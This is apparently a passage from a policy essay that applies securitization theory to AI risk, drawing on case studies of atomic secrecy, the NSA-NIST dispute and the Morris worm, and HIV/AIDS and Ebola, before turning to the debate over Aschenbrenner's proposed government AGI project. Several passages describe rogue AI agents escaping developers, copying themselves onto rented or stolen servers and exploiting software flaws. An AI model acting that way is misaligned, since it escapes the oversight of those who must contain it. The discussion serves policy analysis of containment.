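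Keeping bomb designs secret made some sense in 1946, even though Soviet spies obtained many of them. A bomb does nothing until a person uses it, and the danger was what another government might do. A rogue AI agent is dangerous because nobody directs it, not even the country that built it. The people who have to stop it may be network administrators in hospitals, banks and foreign ministries, and a rule like the one for restricted data would deny them information they need about its behavior. Secrecy still makes sense for the model's files and any unrepaired software flaws it has exploited, but that is much less than everything known about the subject.

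The Atomic Development Authority would have worked by controlling a scarce material that only large mines and plants could supply. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chips used to train models, which several proposals in Hatz's review would control. Such controls could limit who builds a powerful model. They do much less to contain a finished model, because software is easy to copy and escaped agents may run on ordinary rented or stolen servers that no inspector has listed.

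The atomic case also differs from AI in who controlled the technology at the start. In 1945 the Army owned the atomic program, and the dispute was over how much of it to hand to civilians. Private companies own today's leading AI models, and intelligence agencies would be coming in from outside. The atomic case therefore shows how wartime secrecy can outlast a transfer to civilians, but it is not an example of security agencies taking over an issue that civilians already controlled.

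*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* argues that voters and politicians neglect nuclear war partly because it is so rare, and suggests that misaligned AI might look similarly unlikely in any one year. However, rogue agents can also cause small incidents. Each one gives governments evidence and practice they never had with nuclear war, and a chance to settle questions of authority before a serious emergency.

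### The five questions

Two securitizing moves competed over atomic energy, so each question has two answers.

| Question | International control | National secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | Manhattan Project scientists, then Acheson, Lilienthal and Baruch | The War Department, Vandenberg and other members of Congress |
| What did the speaker say needed protection? | Humanity | The United States and its atomic monopoly |
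| Who accepted the claim? | Ten of the twelve governments on the UN commission, but not the Soviet Union, whose consent was essential | Congress and Truman |
| What extraordinary measures followed? | None | Secrecy by default, FBI loyalty investigations and penalties up to death |
| Which body gained authority? | None | The civilian AEC, with the armed forces as its main customer and the FBI vetting its staff |

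## Computer security in the United States: the NSA, the standards bureau and the first internet worm

In the 1980s two federal agencies competed to protect the US government's unclassified computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and secures American ones. The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, wrote technical standards for government and industry. It was renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, and CAISI is now part of NIST. Unlike work on atomic energy, this work began with civilians, and the NSA became involved later, as it would with AI.

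### How the NSA gained unclassified computers

Under a 1965 law, the Commerce Department set standards for federal computers. In 1977 its standards bureau published the Data Encryption Standard, an open method of scrambling data, and banks came to depend on it. A presidential directive that year left the NSA in charge of protecting communications related to national security and made a Commerce office responsible for the rest. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes confusion over this split and opposition to it among national security officials.

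In 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the historian Fred Kaplan, as retold in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and answered that the problem was much worse than the president thought. On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

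In an internal memo, an assistant to the NSA's director gave a different account of the directive's origin. He wrote that the NSA had "engineered" it and thereby removed the bureau from the work. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page from a privacy group critical of the agency, quotes the memo. Both accounts can be true, since the film may have caught the president's attention while the agency supplied the plan. But if the plan came from the NSA, Reagan's alarm explains when the policy changed better than it explains why the NSA got the job.

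In the 1984 directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, Reagan described a "hostile intelligence threat" to government computers and said that terrorists and criminals could exploit them too. He extended protection to unclassified information on the grounds that harmless pieces can reveal secrets when enough of them are combined. The director of the NSA became "National Manager", with authority to review and approve all standards for securing government computer systems. The standards bureau could still issue standards, but only those that a steering group under the national security adviser approved. An assistant secretary of defense chaired the committee that wrote the detailed policies.

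Reagan let the NSA examine another department's computers only with the consent of that department's head, and he limited its role with private companies to advice and assistance. He did not claim that the nation's survival was at stake, so this was a weak securitizing move by the standard of the 1998 Copenhagen book. It still moved civilian work to an intelligence agency without a vote in Congress.

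### How Congress took the work back

Representative Dan Glickman, who led the hearings on the directive, objected first that the government can avoid public notice, the usual rules for making regulations and oversight by Congress if the president labels a regulation a national security directive. Jack Brooks, who had written the 1965 law, told the same hearings that the NSA "has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". But the directive also had support outside the defense agencies. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's own auditors, the General Accounting Office, called it a positive step toward a policy the government needed.

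Much of the evidence pointed away from foreign spies. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) collects studies of computer crime in government, which found that the usual offender was an insider, often a young employee with a good reputation. GAO had examined 25 systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Only five combined physical, technical and administrative safeguards, and only two gave staff adequate training. The remedy was mostly audits, better passwords and training, which is closer to Corry's risk management than to defense against an enemy. The NSA knew a great deal about enemies, but that gave it no obvious advantage in this kind of work.

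In October 1986, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, turned this disagreement into a public dispute by issuing a policy that created a category of "sensitive but unclassified" information, which could include economic, financial, industrial and agricultural data. Raymond Kammer, the bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. Companies that sold access to news and legal databases feared that the government would restrict what they could offer. Banks were already angry because the NSA planned to stop certifying the Data Encryption Standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and an engineers' association also opposed the policy, and Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it in March 1987.

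The administration's best argument was that the NSA had more technical skill than the bureau and that giving the bureau a larger role would be wasteful. Lieutenant General William Odom, the director of the NSA, said it would duplicate his agency's work. Kammer conceded that the NSA had technical skills that the bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire, but he thought the two agencies could complement each other if the law made clear which one was responsible.

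In the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed on January 8, 1988, Congress made the bureau, rather than the NSA, responsible for standards to protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged that they suited civilian needs. The president could overrule a standard, but had to do so personally and notify Congress. Every agency had to identify its sensitive systems, write security plans for them and train its staff. The government could not use the Act as authority to restrict privately owned or public information.

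Congress desecuritized unclassified computer systems by statute. It was the audience that mattered, and it rejected the NSA's claim to those systems while leaving the agency's authority over classified ones in place. The directive threatened banks and database companies as well as civil liberties, so people who opposed it on principle had commercial allies. Opponents of a security agency's role in AI might not find such allies if the leading companies want government contracts.

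### How the NSA kept its influence

In March 1989, fourteen months after the Act, Kammer, by then the acting director of NIST, signed a memorandum of understanding with the NSA's director. The memorandum created a working group of three people from each agency to review all technical methods for protecting sensitive information before the public saw them. If the group could not settle an issue within 60 days, either agency could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president. NIST could not act in the meantime. NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure products without evaluating the products again, and to ask for the NSA's help on all matters related to cryptographic methods.

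GAO's Milton Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told Congress that NIST seemed to have granted the NSA more than the advisory role the Act intended. NIST replied that the reviews applied only to proposed research projects and gave the working group no power to approve standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay work NIST considered necessary, though he acknowledged that NIST might exercise firm control in practice, whatever the memorandum's wording. Delays most affect an agency with few staff, which cannot easily start other work while it waits.

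In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush formally removed the NSA's responsibility for sensitive unclassified information. But the National Research Council's panel found that NIST still had little room to act independently, because it depended on the NSA for technical help and had promised not to compete with the NSA's product ratings. The panel wanted a private foundation to take over much of the work, but Congress never chartered one.

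Later events support the panel's view. The NSA designed the digital signature method that NIST proposed as a standard in 1991. In 2006 NIST published a random number generator from the NSA, although cryptographers were already suspicious of the generator. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had built in a secret weakness. Because the NSA also breaks codes, it had a reason to want such a weakness that a civilian standards body did not have.

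Money explains part of this dependence. In 1987 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Act would cost the bureau $4 million to $5 million a year. In fiscal year 1990 NIST's whole computer security program received $2.5 million, about half the estimate for the new duties alone. The National Research Council compares this with an NSA budget of around $10 billion, but that figure also covered the NSA's eavesdropping, and the amount for computer security was secret. The bureau also had far fewer people working on cryptography than the NSA, never close to 1 percent as many while it was developing the Data Encryption Standard.

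NIST's computer security division had about 50 employees in 1999, according to Government Executive's *NIST chided for computer security efforts* (1999). Willis Ware, who chaired the advisory board created by the Computer Security Act, thought NIST should be asking for $10 million in new money instead of the $1 million it had requested. By 2004, a lack of money had led NIST to hand the NSA a program for certifying security products that the two agencies had run together, according to FCW's *Budget puts squeeze on computer security research* (2004). Authority moved without any official having to declare a threat, as the Paris School would expect.

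### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which at the time linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at research institutions. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. Morris's father was the chief scientist of the NSA's National Computer Security Center.

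The worm entered computers through flaws in two common programs, one that delivered mail and another that gave out information about users. It also guessed weak passwords and used lists of machines that accepted logins from each other without a password. Morris wanted it to spread unnoticed, so he made it check whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have kept the worm out by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he made it install another one every seventh time a computer reported having one. He badly underestimated how often machines would be reinfected, and they slowed or stopped under the load of dozens of copies.

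Morris had meant to release the worm but could not stop it once it spread. He asked a friend at Harvard to send an anonymous warning with instructions for blocking the worm. The friend posted it at 3:34 a.m., but it took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the chronology in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The worm had clogged the network that carried the warning. Unlike an AI agent, the worm had no goals and could not adapt, but it shows how an outbreak can continue after its author tries to end it.

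Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) traces the usual figure of 6,000 to a guess that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's computers. Someone then applied that proportion to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000 and the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files and did not reach classified systems, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased data, or altered data for weeks without anyone noticing.

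University programmers stopped the worm. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a fix for the mail program on Thursday morning and one for the second flaw late that night. MIT researchers also took the worm apart to learn how it worked. Experts on the affected operating system happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop and helped. Most sites were clean by Friday evening. The Defense Communications Agency's monitoring center had not noticed the attack on its own because the traffic looked routine. The agency cut the mail links between the military and research networks for about a day. Many other sites also disconnected, which protected them but kept them from receiving the fixes.

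The government treated Morris as an ordinary criminal defendant. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which nobody had yet applied to a worm. A jury convicted him in January 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that he had not intended any damage. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he had intended to enter the computers without authorization. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a rogue AI agent, because its developer and user may not have intended any unauthorized entry.

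Within weeks of the worm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for the internet's early development, funded a response center, later called the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its staff collected reports of attacks and software flaws, put experts in touch with one another and published warnings, but they could not order anyone to act. Although the center was created with defense money, it worked in the open and served civilian researchers.

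### Why no emergency powers followed

One reason the worm prompted no emergency order is that it was mostly gone in two days, before officials could have drafted one. It was already over when the NSA's center gathered more than 75 researchers and administrators on November 8 to review it. Within days the press had also identified its author as an American student, so there was no foreign enemy to pursue.

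Defense officials also chose not to raise the alarm. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team on the Computer* (1988) concluded that the department "did not experience a major catastrophe". It proposed that the NSA and NIST together design a permanent national center, mainly for unclassified networks. The reviewers' draft press release covered precautions such as backing up files and not using common words as passwords.

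The law also restrained officials. Participants in the November meeting cautioned that any new arrangement had to respect the Computer Security Act, then ten months old. They also noted that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff, had beaten the worm, and that officials would need the scientists' trust. If officials had tried to take command, they would have reopened a fight that the NSA had just lost and risked alienating the only people who had shown they could beat a worm.

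It is impossible to say which of these reasons mattered most. The size of the danger cannot explain why the NSA gained almost nothing from the worm in 1988, since it had gained authority over civilian systems in 1984 without any comparable incident. An outbreak that lasted for weeks, destroyed data or came from a foreign laboratory would remove most of the restraints that applied in 1988.

### Three patterns in cyber security

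The Copenhagen School at first thought computer security hardly mattered for its theory. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempted securitization with no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum disagreed in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), arguing that a threat to a computer network gains political weight when speakers connect it to the state, the economy or society. They identify three patterns in how this happens.

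In hypersecuritization, speakers warn of a sudden disaster that cascades from one system to the next, as American politicians did in the 1990s when they spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". They have to borrow the image from another kind of war because no computer attack has done comparable harm. The lack of a precedent makes the claim hard to test, and waiting for evidence can sound reckless.

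Everyday security practices connect the danger to people's own experience and make them partly responsible for defending against it. The Pentagon's password advice after the worm is an early, mild example. A careless user then becomes a weak point in the nation's defenses, which gives an employer or agency a reason to monitor that user.

Technification presents an issue as one that only experts can resolve, so that their decisions appear politically neutral. The 1989 memorandum did this by giving a "Technical Working Group" of six officials a political question, whether an intelligence agency should be able to delay civilian standards. But experts also used technical knowledge to end the worm, so technification is harmful only when they settle questions outside their expertise. Experts can explain how a rogue agent copies itself, but their expertise can't settle who should have the power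 to search private servers for it.

Hansen and Nissenbaum test their scheme on the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic, and many commentators called it the first war in cyberspace. NATO backed a cyber defense center in Estonia the following year. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite the center, a US presidential commission in 1996 and a US national strategy in 2003 as evidence that cyber security is now securitized. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a government can create a commission or a research center without breaking any normal rule.

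### September 2001 and privacy law

Some writers, including Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the internet companies, argue that the attacks of September 11, 2001, ended a promising push to regulate how American companies collect personal data. On this view, security agencies came to value the data, and lawmakers lost interest in limiting its collection. If so, securitizing terrorism weakened civilian regulation in a related field without anyone having to argue against privacy.

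The record of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, supports only a weaker claim. In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for an online privacy law. In June 2001 Timothy Muris, President George W. Bush's appointee, replaced the chairman, who had voted with the majority, so the commission had probably lost its majority for legislation three months before the September 11 attacks. In October 2001 Muris announced that he would put more staff into enforcing existing law instead of seeking a new one. He cited the cost of regulation and the poor results of a recent financial privacy law, not terrorism.

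The push for online privacy legislation did not stop immediately after the September 2001 attacks. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill in May 2002, though the full Senate never voted on it. The attacks very likely made such a bill harder to pass by taking up Congress's attention and strengthening the case for surveillance. But the change of administration had already turned the FTC against new legislation, and industry lobbying was strong both before and after the attacks.

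### The five questions

The directive and the worm belong to the same dispute over computer security but give different answers.

| Question | NSDD-145 (1984) | The Morris worm (1988) |
|---|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | Reagan, with a plan from the NSA | Nobody in authority called it a threat to survival |
| What did the speaker say needed protection? | National security, including sensitive unclassified information | Computer networks, with no claim about survival |
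| Who accepted the claim? | The administration, but not Congress | There was no such claim to accept |
| What extraordinary measures followed? | A transfer of civilian work by directive, without public notice or a vote, which Congress reversed | None |
| Which body gained authority? | The NSA, then NIST by law, with the NSA keeping much influence | The CERT Coordination Center, which could advise but not give orders |

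## HIV/AIDS and Ebola: what treating disease as a security threat gained and cost

The atomic and computer security cases mostly support Wæver's suspicion of the security label. Infectious disease is a harder test, because some advocates of the label wanted to save lives and had good reason to think ordinary politics had failed. By the late 1990s, AIDS was killing well over a million people a year, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and rich countries were spending very little to fight it abroad.

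### Resolution 1308

On January 10, 2000, the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting on a health issue, with US Vice President Al Gore presiding. He argued that AIDS was overwhelming health services, orphaning millions of children and killing people in government, and that in unstable societies this would lead to conflict, which would spread the virus further. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* quotes him as saying that the virus "strikes at the military" and subverts the forces of order.

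Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the UN, had put AIDS on the UN Security Council's agenda. *The HIV/AIDS – National Security Nexus* (Feldbaum, 2009), a doctoral thesis based on 27 interviews, finds that Holbrooke cared about the epidemic but also wanted African votes for a cut in American UN dues and hoped to become Gore's secretary of state. To bring AIDS within the Council's mandate, his delegation focused on infection among peacekeepers, a link it later admitted was "overblown".

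The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308* on July 17, 2000. Its preamble warns that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", but its operative part deals almost entirely with peacekeepers. It asks the Secretary-General to provide training and encourages governments to offer their troops voluntary testing.

Many scholars treat the resolution as the moment AIDS became securitized. Rushton (2009), in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, doubts that the Council's members believed the larger claim. The Chinese and Russian delegates did not speak at either meeting, and France was opposed at first. British diplomats backed the resolution in public, but telegrams Rushton obtained show that the Foreign Office worried it fell outside the Council's competence. He thinks no permanent member would have wanted to veto a resolution about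 such a tragedy, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of acceptance. The Council also took no emergency measures afterwards.

### How the claims about armies and states held up

Malawi's ambassador, Yusuf Juwayeyi, objected at the July meeting that the worst-affected countries, including Malawi, Botswana, Zimbabwe and South Africa, had been free of conflict for at least a decade. Later research mostly supported him. *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* (Feldbaum, Lee and Patel, 2006) found no good evidence directly linking the disease to state instability, although life expectancy had fallen below 40 in nine African countries. *HIV/AIDS and security* (McInnes, 2006) called the Council's case "somewhat speculative".

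The evidence for the claim about armies was weak too. According to Rushton, a 2005 review by Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins for UNAIDS, the joint UN program on AIDS, found that writers had copied high infection rates for soldiers from one secondary source to another until opinions passed for facts. Forecasts were no more reliable. In 2002 the US National Intelligence Council predicted that Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China would together have 50 to 75 million infected people by 2010. UNAIDS later estimated that about 34 million people worldwide were living with HIV in 2010.

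Treatment may explain part of the gap between the fears and the outcome, since by 2010 millions of Africans were taking drugs that hardly any could get in 2000. But the figures on armies were already unreliable when people first used them. The Council lost interest as the evidence weakened. It held follow-up meetings in 2001, 2003 and 2005 but none in 2007, and Rushton reports that the review by Barnett and Prins contributed to this. The Council returned to the subject in 2011 with a second resolution.

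Some governments also used the claim that HIV was a security threat to try to keep out peacekeepers who had it. In 2001 Eritrea asked the UN to test the peacekeepers it was sending and exclude any who had HIV. Sudan later announced an "AIDS-free policy" for the African Union troops monitoring Darfur. The UN peacekeeping department's adviser on AIDS told Feldbaum that the issue was "both a genuine concern and a political tactic".

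### Elbe's dilemma

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe accepted that AIDS had become securitized and asked whether this was good. He found that the features of securitization that worried the Copenhagen School could also help people with HIV.

Securitizing a disease mobilizes the state against it. Elbe warned that this shifts the work from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. But in the countries worst affected by AIDS, the state was doing almost nothing. Talk of security got presidents to discuss a disease that many had avoided mentioning, and it moved the work from poorly funded health ministries to offices with money and influence.

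Treating AIDS as a security threat could also make medicine cheaper. TRIPS, the world trade agreement on patents and other intellectual property, has a security exception, which a government can try to use to import cheap versions of patented drugs. Even if it never does, the possibility strengthens its position when it negotiates prices with drug companies.

Elbe also worried about what he called a "threat-defense" logic. Donors who act out of self-interest may help only where their own security is at stake. A government may give drugs first to its soldiers and elites, because they hold the state together, and the public may come to see people with HIV as the danger. Elbe noted that African soldiers often had better access to treatment than civilians, although he knew of no officially documented case of a government taking drugs from civilians to give to troops. But appeals to altruism had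 failed for years, and he thought self-interest might be the only argument left. Armies also needed prevention programs to protect their soldiers and the civilians with whom soldiers had sex.

As evidence on civil liberties, Elbe cited discrimination against Haitians in the United States early in the epidemic and a 2003 British proposal to screen immigrants. Feldbaum replies that such cases have little to do with securitization, since governments already had strong public health powers, which the US Supreme Court had upheld in 1905. He also points out that the CIA can study AIDS without running the response to it. This is a fair correction, but securitization may still make governments more willing to use the powers they have.

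Secrecy is a better documented cost. Feldbaum lists the classification of public health data among the risks of linking AIDS to security. None of the countries that tested their peacekeepers shared the results with the UN, so outsiders could not check the main claim behind Resolution 1308.

Elbe concluded that securitization theory cannot resolve the dilemma. He advised speakers to present security as only one aspect of AIDS, to call it a security "issue" instead of a "threat", and to make clear that the danger was the virus, not the people who had it. This approach would probably reduce the harm, but a milder claim may also attract less money.

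### How much money the security claim raised

International AIDS funding was between $300 million and $400 million a year from 1996 to 1999, according to UNAIDS figures that Feldbaum cites. It rose steeply from 2000. American funding alone went from about $300 million in 1999 to over $1 billion in 2002 and $2.5 billion in 2005. Overall growth in foreign aid cannot explain this increase, because total aid from donor countries rose by only about 14 percent between 2000 and 2003, from $53.6 billion to $61.1 billion.

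Much of the later growth came from the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 with a proposed $15 billion over five years. Elbe counted PEPFAR as a benefit of securitization, but a White House fellow who helped design it told Feldbaum that national security was "hardly mentioned at all". The officials who planned it in secret had asked whether treatment was affordable and would work in Africa, and drug prices had fallen from $12,000 a year per patient to under $300. Of the 15 countries they chose, only Ethiopia and Nigeria were among the five that US intelligence had singled out. Another large new source of money, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, grew out of a 2001 UN General Assembly session where, Rushton notes, delegates said little about security.

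Presenting AIDS as a security threat probably explains a substantial part of the increase in funding between 2000 and 2002, but much less of the larger sums that followed. It may have helped PEPFAR indirectly by making AIDS a subject for heads of government. Feldbaum calls securitization one significant cause among several, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise judgment.

Uganda and Thailand provide better evidence that treating AIDS as a security threat helped. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has said he took AIDS seriously after Fidel Castro told him in 1986 that 18 of 60 Ugandan officers sent to Cuba for training had HIV. Both countries became early successes in limiting its spread, and Feldbaum finds strong evidence that concern for national security was critical to their mobilization. In both, the government that feared for its army also governed the civilians at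 risk, so its interests matched theirs more closely than a foreign donor's might.

### Ebola and Resolution 2177

Selgelid and Enemark's *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* considers the view that governments should apply the security label only to diseases that spread rapidly, because the label can lead them to suspend ordinary rights. The West African Ebola epidemic would qualify. It began in Guinea in December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, and by September 2014 cases were doubling every three weeks.

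On September 2, 2014, the president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that usually keeps its distance from armies, called for military help against Ebola. President Barack Obama announced a deployment to Liberia on September 16. Two days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, which determined that the outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", a much firmer claim than "may pose a risk". The resolution had 130 co-sponsors, more than any earlier resolution, according to the American delegate quoted in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response* (2014).

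The Council asked governments for field hospitals, laboratories and aircraft, and it encouraged the World Health Organization (WHO) to strengthen its technical leadership. It also called on countries to lift the travel and border restrictions that were isolating the region. In doing so, it used the language of security to argue against closing borders, one of the most common security measures.

At the same meeting, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said the response had to grow about twentyfold and announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, the first UN mission created for a health emergency. The civilian mission coordinated UN agencies from Ghana while WHO advised on the disease. It closed in July 2015.

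### Who directed the soldiers

More than 5,000 foreign military personnel went to West Africa, according to *In the Line of Duty*. NDU Press (2016) puts the American peak at 2,692 soldiers in Liberia and Senegal, while other official accounts put it at about 2,800. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's civilian aid agency, directed the American response and had had staff in Liberia for months. In the Army News Service's *Volesky* (2014), the American commander credited USAID with discovering that Liberia had more capacity than planners had thought, which let him bring about 1,000 fewer troops than expected.

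The soldiers built ten treatment units and a 25-bed hospital for infected health workers, which the civilian US Public Health Service staffed. They also trained health workers and ran laboratories. They did not treat patients or enforce quarantines, according to a reporter for the Pulitzer Center.

Britain sent about 750 military personnel to Sierra Leone under a task force led by its civilian aid department, the Department for International Development (DFID). *The 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak in West Africa* reports that local contractors built treatment facilities under military oversight. At Kerry Town, one of six treatment centers that Britain backed, military medics ran a small unit for health workers, and a charity ran a larger unit beside it for the public.

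Civilian direction was weaker inside Sierra Leone. The president put his defense minister in charge of the new National Ebola Response Centre, and British and Sierra Leonean soldiers took command roles there and in the district centers. Boland, Balabanova and Mayhew (2023), in *Examining the militarised hierarchy of Sierra Leone's Ebola response*, interviewed 110 civilian and military responders and found that the centers' strict hierarchy helped reduce conflict among responders. *The political economy of expedience* traces the army's role partly to British support after the civil war of 1991 to 2002, which had left the army well funded compared with other public institutions. Past budgets thus affected who was able to take charge, as they did with the NSA and NIST.

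### What arrived late, and what the quarantine did

Almost all the treatment capacity that American soldiers built in Liberia came too late for the worst of the Ebola epidemic. When the first troops arrived in September 2014, Liberia had about 367 new cases a week, close to the peak. The hospital for health workers did not open until November 7, and the treatment units opened later. By then, new cases had fallen sharply.

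The hospital treated 42 health workers, 18 of whom had Ebola. In April 2015 the *New York Times* reported that the 11 facilities the US military built had treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and that nine of them had treated none. Bangor Daily News' *US military ends Ebola mission in Liberia* (2015) reported that the mission ended in February, months earlier than planned, with many treatment centers empty. The National Interest's *Lessons Forgotten* quotes a Liberian official who thought the help "came too late" but valued the capacity it left behind, and cites a study that credits Liberians' own measures with turning the epidemic around before the troops came. British help was better timed, because Kerry Town opened in November, the month cases in Sierra Leone peaked.

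Sending the troops may have been the right decision even though the beds stayed empty. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by January if nothing changed, and ten treatment units would have been far too few for an epidemic of that size. But the epidemic was already shrinking before most of the units opened, so the deployment cannot be credited with ending it.

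Liberia's own government took the harshest measure a month before Resolution 2177. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf declared a state of emergency on August 6. On August 20 she had soldiers and police seal off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia with perhaps 75,000 residents, where people had recently looted an Ebola holding center. Residents clashed with the soldiers, who opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara, died of his wounds. Food became scarce and expensive. Sirleaf lifted the quarantine after ten days.

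New infections in Monrovia kept rising into September. They fell after residents began searching for sick neighbors and changing how they buried the dead, and as more treatment beds opened. The cordon did not stop the epidemic, though nobody can know how the disease would have spread without it. It also made people in West Point distrust officials who relied on families to report their sick. By Floyd's criteria, Ebola would easily count as a real threat, but the cordon would probably not count as an appropriate response.

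### When a military can help without taking over

The American deployment shows that a military can add resources while a civilian agency stays in charge. This was easier in Liberia because USAID had money, disaster experience and people already in the country, while the Army mostly did construction, transport and training, which required few decisions about the disease itself. The Army also had little reason to want permanent responsibility for epidemics. USAID and the Defense Department together drew up a plan to hand the work to civilians, which Obama approved in January 2015, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Added Speed, Scale to West Africa Ebola Fight*.

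Rogue AI agents would be a less favorable case. An intelligence agency would contribute expert judgment as well as labor, and it might want to keep for its own use the software flaws that the agents had exploited. The civilian body would need its own staff and money before the emergency, as USAID had. Even that would not protect it permanently, since Britain merged DFID into its Foreign Office in 2020 and the United States closed USAID in 2025.

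### The five questions

| Question | HIV/AIDS (2000) | Ebola (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | Holbrooke and Gore | The governments that sponsored Resolution 2177, after MSF had called for military help |
| What did the speaker say needed protection? | African states, their armies and UN peacekeepers | The stability of West Africa and international peace |
| Who accepted the claim? | The Security Council formally, though several members had doubts | The Security Council, with 130 co-sponsors |
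| What extraordinary measures followed? | None from the Council, though funding rose partly because of the claim | A UN emergency mission and foreign military deployments (Liberia's cordon came earlier) |
| Which body gained authority? | No security agency; UNAIDS and the UN peacekeeping department gained modest new duties | USAID and DFID over their countries' responses, and soldiers within Sierra Leone's response centers |

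## The dispute among AI safety researchers over national securitization

Elbe's dilemma was that the security label could both help and harm people with HIV. AI safety researchers have argued over a similar dilemma since June 2024. Most think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether involving defense and intelligence agencies would make one less likely. Some researchers advise or work for governments, so the argument may affect which description of the danger officials hear first.

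### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

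Aschenbrenner expects officials to start taking AI seriously all of a sudden, as they did with Covid in March 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. The trigger might be the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the AI companies, or a frightening demonstration such as AI "autonomously hacking critical systems". The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the computers. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement looser than nationalization, closer to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

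Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also recommends the project and wants it to start early. His most concrete reason, which he considers sufficient on its own, is the risk of theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. He thinks no private company could keep them from a determined Chinese intelligence service. In his view, American intelligence agencies would have to vet and monitor the researchers, and the government would have to guard the data centers.

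He also thinks the head of a company that built superintelligence could overthrow the government. He prefers to rely on courts, Congress and the duty of officers to refuse illegal orders, which have restrained the American armed forces for two centuries. He wants the United States to be far enough ahead of China to slow down when it needs to. With a lead of a year or two, the country could spend six extra months making sure its systems were under control.

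Civilian safety bodies have little to do in this plan. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up. He compares the task to fighting a war, with somebody having to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay the next training run. He contrasts this with spending a few years on careful evaluations and safety standards, which is roughly the work CAISI does. He does want some political oversight. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

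### Whether he described a race or encouraged one

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, replied the following month in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He read *Situational Awareness* through securitization theory. His first premise was that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the situation he claimed to describe. On this view, a government project is not inevitable, because somebody has to persuade officials that the nation's survival depends on it, and Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade them.

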